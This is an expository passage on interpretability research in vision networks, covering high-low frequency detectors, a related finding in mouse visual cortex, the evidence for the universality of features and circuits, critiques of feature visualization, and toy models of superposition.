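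Olah presented the artificial network as one way for the team to check that it wasn't fooling itself. His other way was to edit a trained network. When the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks from InceptionV1, the network misclassified animals that faced right. That experiment tests a circuit on the task the network learned, which a comparison on drawn curves can't do.

The curve neurons are also among the easiest to understand. Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with coverage of about 80% in the early layers. Most of the neurons it didn't understand must therefore be in the later layers, where synthetic examples take more work to make and circuits run through more layers.

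## High-low frequency detectors and the search for them in the brain

People might well guess that a vision network would have curve detectors, and biologists had already found cells in animals that respond to curves. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) describe a family of neurons they had not expected. The family is made up of fifteen of the 256 neurons in mixed3a, the layer just before the one with the curve detectors. Each neuron responds when one side of its patch of the image is full of fine detail, such as feathers, and the other side is smooth or blurred. The name refers to spatial frequency, which is high in fine detail and low in smooth shading.

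The surprise matters because researchers who study neurons by eye may recognise only features they already have in mind. If an unintuitive feature appears in several networks, wishful thinking is a less likely explanation.

The feature makes sense in hindsight because a camera focuses at one distance, so in many photographs the subject is sharp and the background is blurred. A change from sharp to blurred therefore suggests that an object ends there, even if the two sides have the same brightness and colour and an ordinary edge detector has little to respond to. Olah and colleagues think these neurons are one of several ways the network finds object boundaries.

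### What makes them fire

Feature visualization always produced images with fine detail on one side and little on the other, even with the diversity term. Schubert and colleagues found that many of the photographs that most excite neuron 136 show a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the neuron also fires at the text of a watermark and where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen, so it detects the change in frequency whether or not an object ends there.

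For a more controlled test, Schubert and colleagues drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other. They rotated the images in steps and varied the ratio between the two frequencies, so that the result would not depend on one particular pair. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the family covered all 360°. As with curves, a half turn gives a different stimulus, because the fine and coarse sides swap places.

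The evidence for high-low frequency detectors is good, but there is less of it than for curve detectors. Olah and colleagues say that all their arguments about curves could be adapted to high-low frequency detectors. But Schubert and colleagues report no blind labelling of photographs and no hand-written version of the circuit, so we know less about what these neurons' weak responses mean.

### Two textures in different arrangements

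A network could build such a detector in at least two ways. It could combine earlier neurons that already respond to a change of texture in a particular direction. Or it could combine neurons that measure texture without regard to direction, and get the orientation from their spatial arrangement. Both would give much the same responses, so Schubert and colleagues looked at the weights to tell them apart.

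Most of the strong weights from layer conv2d2 to neuron 110 come from two groups of neurons. One group excites neuron 110 on the left of the filter and inhibits it on the right, and the other does the reverse. The same two groups appear for every detector in the family, but in different positions. One group seems to respond to fine textures and the other to coarse ones.

To check that the groups were real, Schubert and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers by multiplying two much smaller ones. Let $W_{d,c}(x,y)$ be the weight from earlier neuron $c$ to detector $d$ at position $(x,y)$ in the filter. With two factors, the approximation is

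$$W_{d,c}(x,y) \approx S_{d,1}(x,y)\,C_{1,c} + S_{d,2}(x,y)\,C_{2,c}, \qquad C_{k,c} \ge 0$$

The channel factor $C$ lists how strongly each earlier neuron belongs to each group, and all the detectors share it. The spatial factor $S$ is a small grid for each detector, with positive values where a group excites the detector and negative values where the group inhibits it. The factorisation is one-sided because only $C$ has to be non-negative.

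Schubert and colleagues show this factorisation for six detectors. With 3 × 3 filters and 192 neurons in conv2d2, the six detectors have 10,368 weights in total. The factorisation describes these weights with 492 numbers, of which 108 are spatial and 384 are for channels. Schubert and colleagues don't report how much of the weights this leaves unexplained.

The grids for the two groups are almost exact opposites, so if $C$ could be negative, a single factor meaning "fine minus coarse" would fit the weights nearly as well as two. Requiring $C$ not to be negative keeps the groups apart, so the number of groups is partly a product of the method. What the groups respond to is better evidence that they are meaningful.

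Each row of $C$ is a direction in conv2d2, so Schubert and colleagues could study it like a neuron. Feature visualization produced a generic fine texture for one row and a generic smooth texture for the other. They then filled images with a single frequency and rotated them. The responses changed little with rotation, but one row, which they call the HF-factor, responded to high frequencies, and the other, the LF-factor, responded to low ones.

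As a simplified example of how the two factors produce an orientation, suppose a detector divides its patch into left and right halves. It adds HF-factor activity on the left and LF-factor activity on the right, and subtracts HF-factor activity on the right and LF-factor activity on the left. A second detector has all the signs reversed.

| Image | HF-factor (left, right) | LF-factor (left, right) | Fine-left detector | Fine-right detector |
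|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine left, smooth right | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Smooth left, fine right | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Fine throughout | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth throughout | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

For the first image, the fine-left detector receives 1 + 1 = 2 and the fine-right detector receives −2, which the ReLU turns into zero. A uniform texture gives zero in both. If we turn the grid by 90°, the same two inputs give a detector for fine detail above and smooth shading below, and other angles give the rest of the family. The curve circuits have the same equivariance, except that the inputs here have no orientation.

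The two factors may be so clean partly because of InceptionV1's architecture. As with the curve detectors, the network reduces the incoming channels to a smaller number before it applies the larger filters, which has much the same form as the factorisation. The HF-factor also responds slightly to bright greens and magentas, which may explain why those colours appear on the high-frequency side of the feature visualizations.

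One input, neuron 181 in conv2d2, already responds to a contrast between textures in a particular direction. If detector 70 used that direction, the weights between them should form a positive stripe down the middle of the filter. Instead, neuron 181 contributes in the same places as the other fine-texture neurons, perhaps because it responds more strongly to high frequencies.

### What the next layer does with them

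Schubert and colleagues ranked the neurons of mixed3b by the strength of their weights from the family of high-low frequency detectors, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Eight of the top twenty help detect boundaries. The family also contributes to neurons for bumps, line-like and curve-like shapes, and textures.

Schubert and colleagues call boundary detection by far the family's main use. Eight out of twenty is harder to interpret without knowing how many of mixed3b's 480 neurons detect boundaries, which they don't report. The wiring is more persuasive. Neuron 345, for instance, detects vertical boundaries by combining edges, colour contrasts, the ends of lines and changes of frequency. Fine-left and fine-right detectors excite it about equally, as a boundary detector requires, because an object can be on either side of its outline. In the table above, adding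 the two detectors' responses gives 2 for either arrangement and 0 for a uniform texture.

Some mixed3b neurons also have negative weights from the high-low frequency detectors in parts of the patch where an object has to continue unbroken, because a change of frequency there is evidence against that object.

All this comes from reading the weights. Schubert and colleagues don't report testing the network with the fifteen neurons removed, so we don't know how much it depends on them to find boundaries.

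### The same detectors in other networks

Schubert and colleagues found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 (a later relative of InceptionV1) and ResNetV2-50, a 50-layer network of a different design. They did not have to search for directions that combine several neurons. In each network, the neurons formed a family that covered all orientations.

The detectors also appeared at similar relative depths, measured as the layer's number divided by the total number of layers. They were about 33% of the way through both Inception networks and about 29% of the way through AlexNet and ResNetV2-50. The agreement is a little less impressive for AlexNet, because it has so few layers that moving the detectors by one layer would change its figure by more than ten percentage points.

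All these networks learned from ImageNet. Schubert and colleagues also looked at an AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs labelled by type of place. They found candidate high-low frequency detectors for three orientations, which is suggestive but well short of a complete family.

Schubert and colleagues then factorised the weights of the detectors in AlexNet and in versions of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. Each time they found one factor for high frequencies and one for low, and the factors' spatial grids were again nearly opposite. They say that similar factors appear even in models without InceptionV1's bottleneck, so the bottleneck can't be the whole explanation.

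The networks also seem to compute the feature in the same way. They could have built the detectors from inputs that already had an orientation, but they didn't. This is evidence for the same circuit, in the sense used earlier. The neuron-matching studies can't provide such evidence because they rely on correlations between responses.

The evidence still comes from a handful of examples. Schubert and colleagues give no count of the detectors in the other networks and no measure of how closely the families resemble each other. They also have no control. A factorisation with two factors always returns two, and without trying it on other families of neurons or on untrained networks, we can't tell how often it would return a similar pair. They judged by eye that the factors were "high" and "low". They displayed the detectors for InceptionV4 but the factors for InceptionV3, so the evidence for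 each network is incomplete. Since they don't say how many networks they searched, we can't tell whether any lacked the detectors.

### A prediction about animals

All these networks use convolution and learned from labelled photographs with similar methods, but an animal's brain has far less in common with them. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that if artificial networks could predict a previously unknown feature that biologists then found, this would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature.

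Ding, Tran and colleagues (2025) have since described a possible match in mice in a preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*. The journal version appeared in February 2026 as *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. The researchers wanted to know which changes to an image a cell ignores, without deciding in advance what those changes might be, and weren't looking for high-low frequency detectors.

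Their method is called an inception loop, though it is unrelated to InceptionV1. They showed 5,100 greyscale ImageNet photographs to awake mice and recorded thousands of cells at once in the primary visual cortex. Overnight, they trained a small convolutional network to predict each cell's response to any image. Across 33,714 cells from 14 mice, its predictions for new photographs had a median correlation of 0.71 with the real responses, after an adjustment for noise in the recordings. They could then test millions of images on the network instead of on the mice.

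For each cell, Ding and colleagues first found the image with the highest predicted response. They then searched for 20 images that were as different from each other as possible but would still excite the cell strongly, by minimising

$$L = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \max\!\left(0.85 - \frac{r_i}{r_{\text{best}}},\; 0\right) - \lambda \min_{i \ne j} d(I_i, I_j)$$

Here $r_i$ is the predicted response to image $I_i$, $r_{\text{best}}$ is the response to the best image, and $d$ is the pixel difference between two images. The first term penalises any image whose predicted response falls below 85% of the best. The second rewards a larger difference between the two most similar images, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. This is close to feature visualization with a diversity term, except that the experimenters could show the results to the animal. The real cells responded to these images 75% as strongly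 as to the best image, below the predicted 85%.

For a few cells, the 20 images showed the same stripes shifted by different amounts, as we would expect from Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells. For many others, the receptive field had two parts. One part contained the same pattern in every image, and the other contained different pieces of a single texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance.

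They tested the description by building new images from it, with a fixed pattern in one part and random pieces of the preferred texture in the other. Real cells responded to these 86% as strongly as to the original 20 images. When the texture filled the whole receptive field, they responded only 31% as strongly. So the division into two parts is a property of the cells and not just of the network that predicted them. Recordings with electrodes gave similar results.

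### Fine and coarse in the mouse

The two parts also tend to prefer different frequencies, which links these cells to high-low frequency detectors. In a sample of 1,200 cells from six mice, about 77% preferred finer detail in the texture part than in the fixed part, and about 5% preferred the opposite.

Ding and colleagues then tested whether the cells favour boundaries between frequencies. They took photographs of birds with hand-drawn outlines and replaced the bird and the background with striped patterns. The stripes were either the same throughout the image or differed across the outline in frequency, orientation or both. For 99.1% of the cells, the most exciting image contained a boundary. The stripes in that image differed in frequency alone for 39.2% of cells, in orientation alone for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%.

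Three of the four types of image contained a boundary, so a high share of cells was likely to prefer one by chance. But when Ding and colleagues ran the same test on simulated simple and complex cells, 83.3% of the simple ones and 75% of the complex ones preferred uniform stripes. The preference for boundaries is therefore real, at least in the stand-in network. The preference for a difference in frequency is more modest. If all three types of boundary were equally effective, about 67% of cells would prefer one with a difference in frequency, and the actual figure is 77.5%.

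The same tendency is weak in natural images. Ding and colleagues varied the content of one part while keeping the other unchanged, and correlated the varied part's frequency with the predicted response. The median correlation was 0.09 for the texture part and −0.14 for the fixed part. Both correlations have the expected sign, but frequency in these images accounts for only about 1 or 2% of the variation in a typical cell's response.

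All the results about frequency come from the stand-in network. The mice saw the images built from two parts, but not the striped birds.

### How close the match is

The prediction has come partly true. Researchers using a method that made no assumptions about frequency found cells that tend to prefer fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. The cells' purpose also seems similar. In a University of Göttingen press release, Andreas Tolias, the senior researcher, describes differences in texture and frequency as the signals needed to separate an object from its background. In the striped images, the two parts of the cells' receptive fields lined up with high and low frequencies rather than with bird and background. Schubert and colleagues likewise found that the neurons they studied detect changes in frequency rather than objects as such.

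Ding and colleagues write in the journal version that the property "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors. The preprint's abstract went further and suggested that universal visual representations govern both brains and artificial networks. The journal abstract leaves out this suggestion, which seems right because the cells differ from the network's neurons in several ways.

The mouse cells differ most from InceptionV1's detectors in how they respond to the coarse half of the image. In InceptionV1, both factors respond to a general level of detail, so any smooth region should work on the low-frequency side. The mouse cells respond to different pieces of texture on the fine side but respond best to a particular pattern on the coarse side. Replacing that pattern with random pieces of photographs cut the real cells' responses to 55%. In the preprint, Ding and colleagues also tried a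 model in which both parts could vary like textures, but the images it produced gave only 69% of the predicted response to the normal two-part images. A typical mouse cell is therefore closer to a pattern detector with a patch of texture beside it than to a pure comparison of two frequencies.

The two halves also matter less equally in the mouse than in the network. In the network, the grids for the HF-factor and the LF-factor are nearly symmetric. In the mouse, blanking out the fixed part of the best image left 74% of the response, but blanking out the texture part left only 33%.

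High-low frequency detectors make up about 6% of mixed3a and are clearly distinct from their neighbours. In the mouse, by contrast, about three quarters of the sampled cells have the frequency bias, and the degree of bipartite invariance varies continuously from cell to cell. The mouse result looks more like a general tendency of the visual cortex than a specialised family. "High frequency" also means something different for a mouse. In the striped images, one cycle of the finer patterns covered about 6 to 16 degrees of the visual field, several times the width of a thumb at arm's length.

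Psychologists had already described the cue these cells respond to, though the cells themselves may have been unknown. Ding and colleagues cite psychological research from 1986 in which people tended to see the region with higher frequency as the object.

Ding and colleagues compare their findings with artificial networks only in words, without measuring similarity. They also acknowledge that other species, such as monkeys, may differ. For a closer comparison, researchers could show mice the drawings that Schubert and colleagues used and plot each cell's response against orientation and frequency ratio.

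Their study does include some wiring data, from a dataset that combines recordings of a mouse's visual cortex with a map of its synapses. For 706 connected pairs of cells, they compared how varied each cell's 20 images were. The receiving cell's images were more varied than the sending cell's, by 0.16 on a scale where an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1. For pairs that ran close together without connecting, the difference was 0.14. This mildly supports the idea that the cortex builds tolerance to change step by step. It doesn't show whether a two-part cell gets its fine side from one group of cells and its coarse side from another, as the network's detectors do.

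## The universality claim of 2020: its evidence and its assumptions

Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In* in March 2020, before most of the detailed work on curve and high-low frequency detectors came out. They make three claims in it, which they call speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
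2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand rigorously.
3. "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

Olah and colleagues modeled their three claims on the three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann's first two survive in modern biology, but his third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. They thought a strong version of an idea was worth stating even at the risk of a similar mistake.

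### From the first layer to the later ones

*Zoom In* begins its argument for universality, its third claim, with Gabor filters, which nearly everyone agrees appear in the first layers of vision networks. It suggests that if later layers also have meaningful features, it would not be surprising for those features to recur across networks too. And if the same features recur in several layers, it would be natural for them to connect in the same ways.

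The premise that networks have similar first layers mostly holds, at least for networks with wide filters and detailed training photographs. Extending it to later layers is harder to justify. The extension assumes that later layers have meaningful features, which many researchers doubted in 2020. Some thought that networks respond mainly to texture or to patterns too subtle for people to see. Also, the best explanations for why first layers are similar rely on the statistics of pixels, which are the same for every network.

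We can try to extend the argument one layer at a time. If two first layers contain the same filters in a different order, the second layers receive the same information and might learn the same features. But small differences accumulate across layers. If each layer kept only 90% of the previous layer's agreement, about 59% would be left after five layers. The neuron-matching studies found less agreement in deeper layers. So it wouldn't be surprising for later layers to have either recurring or different features.

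The step from features to circuits is stronger, provided that the layers match completely. Suppose two networks share every feature $x$ in one layer and a feature $y$ in the next, where $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$. Whenever $y$ is positive, the two weighted sums must agree:

$$(w - w')\cdot x + (b - b') = 0$$

This requires identical weights and constants if the features in $x$ vary independently, but not if they overlap. For example, if the third feature is the sum of the first two, the weights (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) all give the same result. Two networks could therefore share every feature and still have different circuits. Neurons in real layers overlap a good deal. A network that lacks one of the features would also have to use others in its place, which changes the weights again.

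### Two panels of pictures

As evidence, Olah and colleagues show examples of both curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors from each of AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also report seeing a couple of low-level features in InceptionV3, in models trained on the Places365 dataset instead of ImageNet, and repeatedly in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch. They say that every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully contained curve detectors.

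The panels cover a wider range of designs than the four AlexNets of Li and colleagues. But they include no counts or measure of similarity, so a reader can't tell whether each network has a full family of curve detectors or whether the detectors respond most strongly to similar curves.

The team saw combing, those odd perpendicular lines, in curve detectors from many models, including some trained on Places365. This is better evidence in one respect, because people searching for curve detectors will tend to find curves, but the team had no reason to look for combing.

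Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal and said they had not yet done enough comparative work to give confident answers. They suspected the hypothesis was true, but did not know whether these low-level features were the exception or the rule.

### The proof they asked for

They also explain why they didn't rely on the earlier matching studies. A fur detector and a sophisticated detector for dogs' bodies could correlate strongly and still be different features. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 photographs contain dogs, all furry, and another 20 contain cats or furry rugs but no dogs. If one neuron fires for fur and the other for dogs, both without error, their correlation is 0.90, and they differ only on those 20 photographs.

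The Clarity team found a similar case in InceptionV1. A neuron in mixed3b correlates more strongly with cats than with any other concept in a labelled set, but it appears to detect whiskers that point left.

Olah and colleagues wanted researchers to characterise several features in detail and then show that the same features, not just correlated ones, form in many models. For circuits, researchers would need to find matching features across several layers of several models and show that the weights connecting those features have the same structure in each model.

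The team planned an article comparing curve detectors between models, which might have partly addressed this. It was to be the third of three on curves, after one on the neurons' behaviour and one on their circuits. The Circuits thread lists nine articles, including the first two on curves but not the comparison. The journal Distill went on hiatus in July 2021, but its editors said that existing threads could still grow (Distill, 2021), so the hiatus alone doesn't explain why the comparison is missing.

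### Six assumptions

To get from the panels to the general claim, we need several assumptions. Olah and colleagues state some of them openly and qualify others:

1. The neuron is usually the right unit to compare.
2. We can recognise that two features are the same from what they respond to.
3. Features are discrete items that researchers could catalogue.
4. Evidence from early vision extends to deeper layers and other tasks.
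5. The data and the task cause the likeness, not a shared architecture.
6. Circuits recur along with features.

Olah and colleagues define features as directions, but their panels show individual neurons. This is reasonable where the ReLU makes single neurons a natural place to store features, and Kapoor and colleagues later found that neurons in separately trained convolutional networks do align better than rotated ones.

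Comparing networks neuron by neuron works less well when the neurons are polysemantic. InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in mixed4c, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. If another network kept a separate car neuron in that layer, a comparison of neurons would show a difference even though both networks represent cars. Circuits also become harder to compare, because when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single set of weights stands for 25 possible connections between features.

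The choice of neurons also matters in residual networks, where each block of layers adds its output to a running total. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues expect the running total to be unusually polysemantic and recommend studying the neurons inside the blocks. The high-low frequency detectors that Schubert and colleagues show from ResNetV2-50 come from inside a block.

If two neurons responded identically to every possible image, their features would be the same. But researchers can test only a small sample of images, and the fur example shows how much the choice of sample matters. They can look for images on which the two candidate features should disagree, such as a rug or a closely clipped dog. To do that, they must first think of the alternative feature, which is difficult if the feature is as unfamiliar as high-low frequency detectors once were.

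Another way to check what a neuron detects is to examine its circuit. A fur detector and a dog-body detector should have different inputs, and later neurons should use them differently. Olah and colleagues applied such checks to curve detectors in InceptionV1, but the panels include no such checks for the other networks.

Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table of visual features", which would need discrete entries. Chemical elements are discrete, with nothing between hydrogen and helium, but curves vary continuously in orientation and radius, and a network covers that range with however many neurons it happens to learn.

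Suppose one network has ten evenly spaced curve detectors, 36° apart, and another has eight, 45° apart, with one detector in each network at 0°. Only two of the ten have a partner within 5°, and six have one within 10°. The two networks match completely if the catalogue lists only "curve detectors", but mostly differ if it lists exact orientations. Schubert and colleagues report that the orientations of high-low frequency detectors do vary slightly between networks.

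Whether a feature counts as universal depends partly on how broadly we define it. The team ran into this problem when it sorted the 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers into families. It suspected that some families were real but considered many others categories of convenience. Such categories can still help researchers navigate a network, but finding them in other networks is weaker evidence of what networks learn.

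Both panels show features from roughly the first third of the network. The team had good practical reasons to start there, but the features that are easiest to study may also be the most likely to recur, since they are closest to the pixels. This selection could explain why the first examples looked so universal. Olah and colleagues don't report how many other families they looked for in the other networks without success, so we can't calculate how often families recur.

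Some later features almost certainly depend on the task. About a hundred of ImageNet's categories are kinds of dog, so InceptionV1 has many neurons for dogs' heads and snouts. A network that only has to distinguish kitchens from car parks needs them much less. A universality claim about later layers therefore needs a defined range of tasks. Places365 is only a modest test of universality across tasks because, like ImageNet, it is a set of photographs that networks learn to classify.

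Apparent patterns in later layers can be hard to verify. AlexNet's later layers seem to divide related neurons between its two branches, but Voss and colleagues found the groups so small and numerous that they couldn't be sure the pattern wasn't noise.

All four networks in the panels apply filters at every position, use ReLUs and were trained on ImageNet. Their similar features could therefore result from their similar designs or from their similar training images.

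*Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) describes a pattern that shows how a shared design can make comparisons between networks misleading. In the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19, the weights form horizontal bands. AlexNet has no such bands, and it also lacks global average pooling. This pooling averages each channel over all positions before the final classification, and so discards where things are in the image. Petrov and colleagues suspected that the bands help preserve information about vertical position that pooling would otherwise destroy.

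To test this, they trained a simpler network, which developed bands with pooling but not without it. The version without pooling also had 49 times as many weights in its fully connected layer and overfitted to the training photographs. When they turned all the photographs by 90°, the bands turned as well. They repeated both experiments on the three standard networks, and rotating the photographs changed the bands in all three. Removing the pooling eliminated the bands in InceptionV1 and ResNet50, but not in VGG19.

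Someone who compared only those three networks might have called weight banding universal. It depends on the data, as universality would predict, but in most of these networks it also depends on global average pooling, a design choice. Curve detectors appear in AlexNet, which doesn't use global average pooling, so pooling of that kind can't be what produces them. The panels don't rule out other shared causes, such as convolution itself.

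Other evidence favours the data as the explanation. Voss and colleagues report that AlexNet's split between Gabor filters and colour detectors also appears in other architectures whose first layers are divided in two, even when those models are trained on the Places dataset. This finding covers only one large-scale pattern near the input. Schubert and colleagues expect most practical datasets to produce high-low frequency detectors, but acknowledge that an artificial one might not. The detectors would then still be universal, but only among networks that learn from ordinary photographs.

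Schubert and colleagues found some direct evidence of shared circuits for high-low frequency detectors, which receive the same two kinds of input in three other networks. This evidence covers only the detectors' immediate inputs, whereas the standard in *Zoom In* requires evidence across several layers.

Voss and colleagues also compared the weights between the first two convolutional layers in two versions of InceptionV1, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places365. They took the absolute value of each weight and applied singular value decomposition, which approximates a table by a sum of simple patterns:

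$$|W| \approx \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \cdots$$

Each $u$ assigns a number to every neuron in the first layer, and each $v$ assigns one to every neuron in the second. Neurons with similar numbers tend to connect to the same neurons in the other layer. The patterns are ordered by their sizes $\sigma$, with the most important first. In both versions, the first pattern separated colour from black and white, and the second seemed to concern frequency.

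This suggests that the two networks group their connections in similar ways. It doesn't show that they have the same circuits, because taking absolute values makes a weight of 2, which excites, identical to a weight of −2, which inhibits. *Curve Circuits* studies curve detectors only in InceptionV1, so it doesn't show whether AlexNet or VGG19 detects curves the same way.

### Recognition by eye

Some of the apparent universality could also come from how researchers interpret feature visualizations. A researcher who knows what a curve detector looks like may accept a poor match in another network. The visualizations might also give a misleading impression of what a neuron does, even when everyone agrees on what they show.

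Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this second possibility in *Don't trust your eyes*. They first altered networks so that the visualizations showed arbitrary images while the networks still classified photographs almost as before. This proves only that visualizations can fail to reflect a network's behaviour. Their experiment on an ordinary InceptionV1 is more relevant, because nobody had tampered with the networks in *Zoom In*.

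Geirhos and colleagues made visualizations for neurons in its last layer, where each neuron stands for a known category. They then fed the pictures back into the network. If a picture made for the cat neuron shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate many of the same neurons along the way as a photograph of a cat. They measured the similarity of the activations in each layer with a rank correlation and rescaled it:

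$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{vis}}$ is the correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same category, $r_{\text{same}}$ is the correlation between photographs within a category, and $r_{\text{diff}}$ is the correlation between photographs from different categories. If these were 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30, the score would be 0.1. A score of 1 would mean that visualizations resemble photographs of their own category as much as those photographs resemble each other.

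The score stayed near zero through the first two thirds of the layers, where the cat visualization was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza would be. It rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images.

This is a serious problem for last-layer neurons, but how much it matters for curve detectors is less clear. Geirhos and colleagues examined the early layers only to see how they responded to pictures made for the last layer. They didn't make pictures for neurons in mixed3b, which are only a few layers from the pixels, so there is less room for a picture to activate them by an unusual route. A visualization of a cat can also have strange colours and textures but still show the right arrangement of eyes and whiskers, although Geirhos and colleagues reply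 that some similarity should then appear in the middle layers.

They also prove a more general result. Suppose we know a neuron's highest and lowest responses and the images that produce them, and we want to predict its response to a new image. If we guess the midpoint, our error is at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method can guarantee a smaller error.

The problem arises even for a neuron that computes a weighted sum of two pixels, each between 0 and 1. Whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9, the highest response is 1, when both pixels are bright, and the lowest is 0, when both are dark. But if only the first pixel is bright, the response is 0.9 with the first set of weights and 0.1 with the second. The image that produces the highest response therefore shows the sign of each weight but not its size. Of the function types that Geirhos and colleagues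 considered, only constant functions and straight-line functions of a single variable allow the response itself to be predicted reliably.

This result is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that visualizations usually mislead. It also assumes we know nothing else about the neuron. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore rather than confirm, together with other methods such as looking at photographs from the dataset. Olah and colleagues had already recommended combining methods.

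For curve detectors in InceptionV1, the team has a good reply, because only one of its seven arguments rests directly on feature visualization. The tests with blind labels, rotated photographs and drawn curves measure how the neurons respond to images that nobody optimised for them, including images that produce weak responses. The team also tested a hand-written network on drawn curves. The arguments from weights are slightly less independent of feature visualization, because the team partly used it to decide what the neighbouring neurons detect.

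The reply doesn't cover the panels, because Olah and colleagues don't report running the rotated photographs or drawn curves through AlexNet, VGG19 or ResNetV2-50. Schubert and colleagues likewise relied on feature visualizations to identify the two input factors of high-low frequency detectors outside InceptionV1. The nearly opposite arrangement of the weights supports their reading, but it can't show that one input responds to fine detail and the other to coarse. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to the comparison between networks, which universality depends on. Showing every network the same drawn images and comparing the tuning curves would be a fairly direct way to answer it.

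### If the claim is false

Olah and colleagues say that circuits research could survive without universality, which they don't say of their first two claims. Their findings about InceptionV1 would still be true of that model. But they compare the absence of universality to a world in which every species has cells with different organelles and proteins. Biologists there might study only the cells of a few important species. If every animal had an unrelated anatomy, they might study humans and a couple of domestic animals. Interpretability researchers would likewise have to concentrate on a few important models.

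Networks could also share ways of building features without sharing the features themselves. Olah and colleagues call these patterns circuit motifs, after a term in systems biology. In one motif, a network detects two cases separately and then combines them, as InceptionV1 does with dogs' heads facing left and right. A network that never sees a dog could do the same with cars. Olah and colleagues report seeing the same motifs repeatedly in InceptionV1 and other models, and suggest that motifs may eventually matter more than individual circuits.

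## Superposition and the curve detectors re-examined

The panels in *Zoom In* and most of the matching studies compare single neurons. This is a fair test of universality only if networks represent each feature in a single neuron, which InceptionV1 doesn't always do. For example, it represents cars with a dedicated neuron in mixed4c but spreads the car feature across several dog neurons in the next layer.

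### Cars among the dog neurons

Olah and colleagues point out that InceptionV1 had already isolated cars in one neuron before it mixed them with dogs in polysemantic neurons, so the mixing can't be due to a failure to separate the two. They think it saves neurons for more important tasks. As long as few photographs show both a dog and a car, a later layer can usually detect which one is present.

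In a made-up example, four neurons each respond to dogs seen from a different side, and a car activates all four at half strength. In the next layer, a car detector adds up the four activations and subtracts 1. A detector for dogs seen from side 1 takes the first neuron's activation and subtracts a third of the sum of the other three.

| Image | The four dog neurons | Car detector | Side-1 dog detector |
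|---|---|---|---|
| Dog from side 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog from side 1 and car | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Dogs from sides 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

The four neurons represent five features, and the next layer can recover any one of them without error when it occurs alone. Features that occur together can cause errors. For example, two dogs seen from different sides excite the car detector as much as a car does.

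### A network small enough to solve

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether training produces arrangements like this. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the AI company Olah had moved to from OpenAI. They trained very small networks on artificial data so they would know the features in advance.

Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ features. A feature is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a smaller number $m$ of hidden values $h$ and then tries to rebuild it:

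$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the table $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. A floppy-ear detector would have a high importance in a network that has to tell dogs apart.

Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier result on linear networks to show that the loss then behaves like

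$$\sum_i I_i\big(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network stores more features. The second measures interference, which appears whenever two stored features have overlapping directions. With the ReLU, and only one feature active at a time at full strength, the interference term becomes $\sum I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i + b_j)^2$. A negative overlap now adds nothing to this term, because the ReLU sets the unwanted output to zero. A slightly negative $b_j$ does the same for small positive overlaps.

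A network with a single hidden value and two equally important features can store one feature and drop the other, or store both in opposite directions as $h = x_1 - x_2$. For a linear network, the formula gives a loss of 1 for dropping a feature and 2 for storing both. With the ReLU, storing both features gives the outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, which are exactly right when only one feature is active but wrong when both are.

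So the choice depends on how often both features are active. If each is active with probability $p = 1 - S$, the average loss is $p^2/3$ for storing both and $p/3 - p^2/4$ for dropping one and always guessing its average. Storing both gives four times the loss of dropping one when both features are always present, but only about a ninth of the loss when each is present a tenth of the time. The losses are equal at $p = 4/7$. Elhage and colleagues also found such abrupt switches between strategies in trained networks, and compare them to phase changes such as water freezing.

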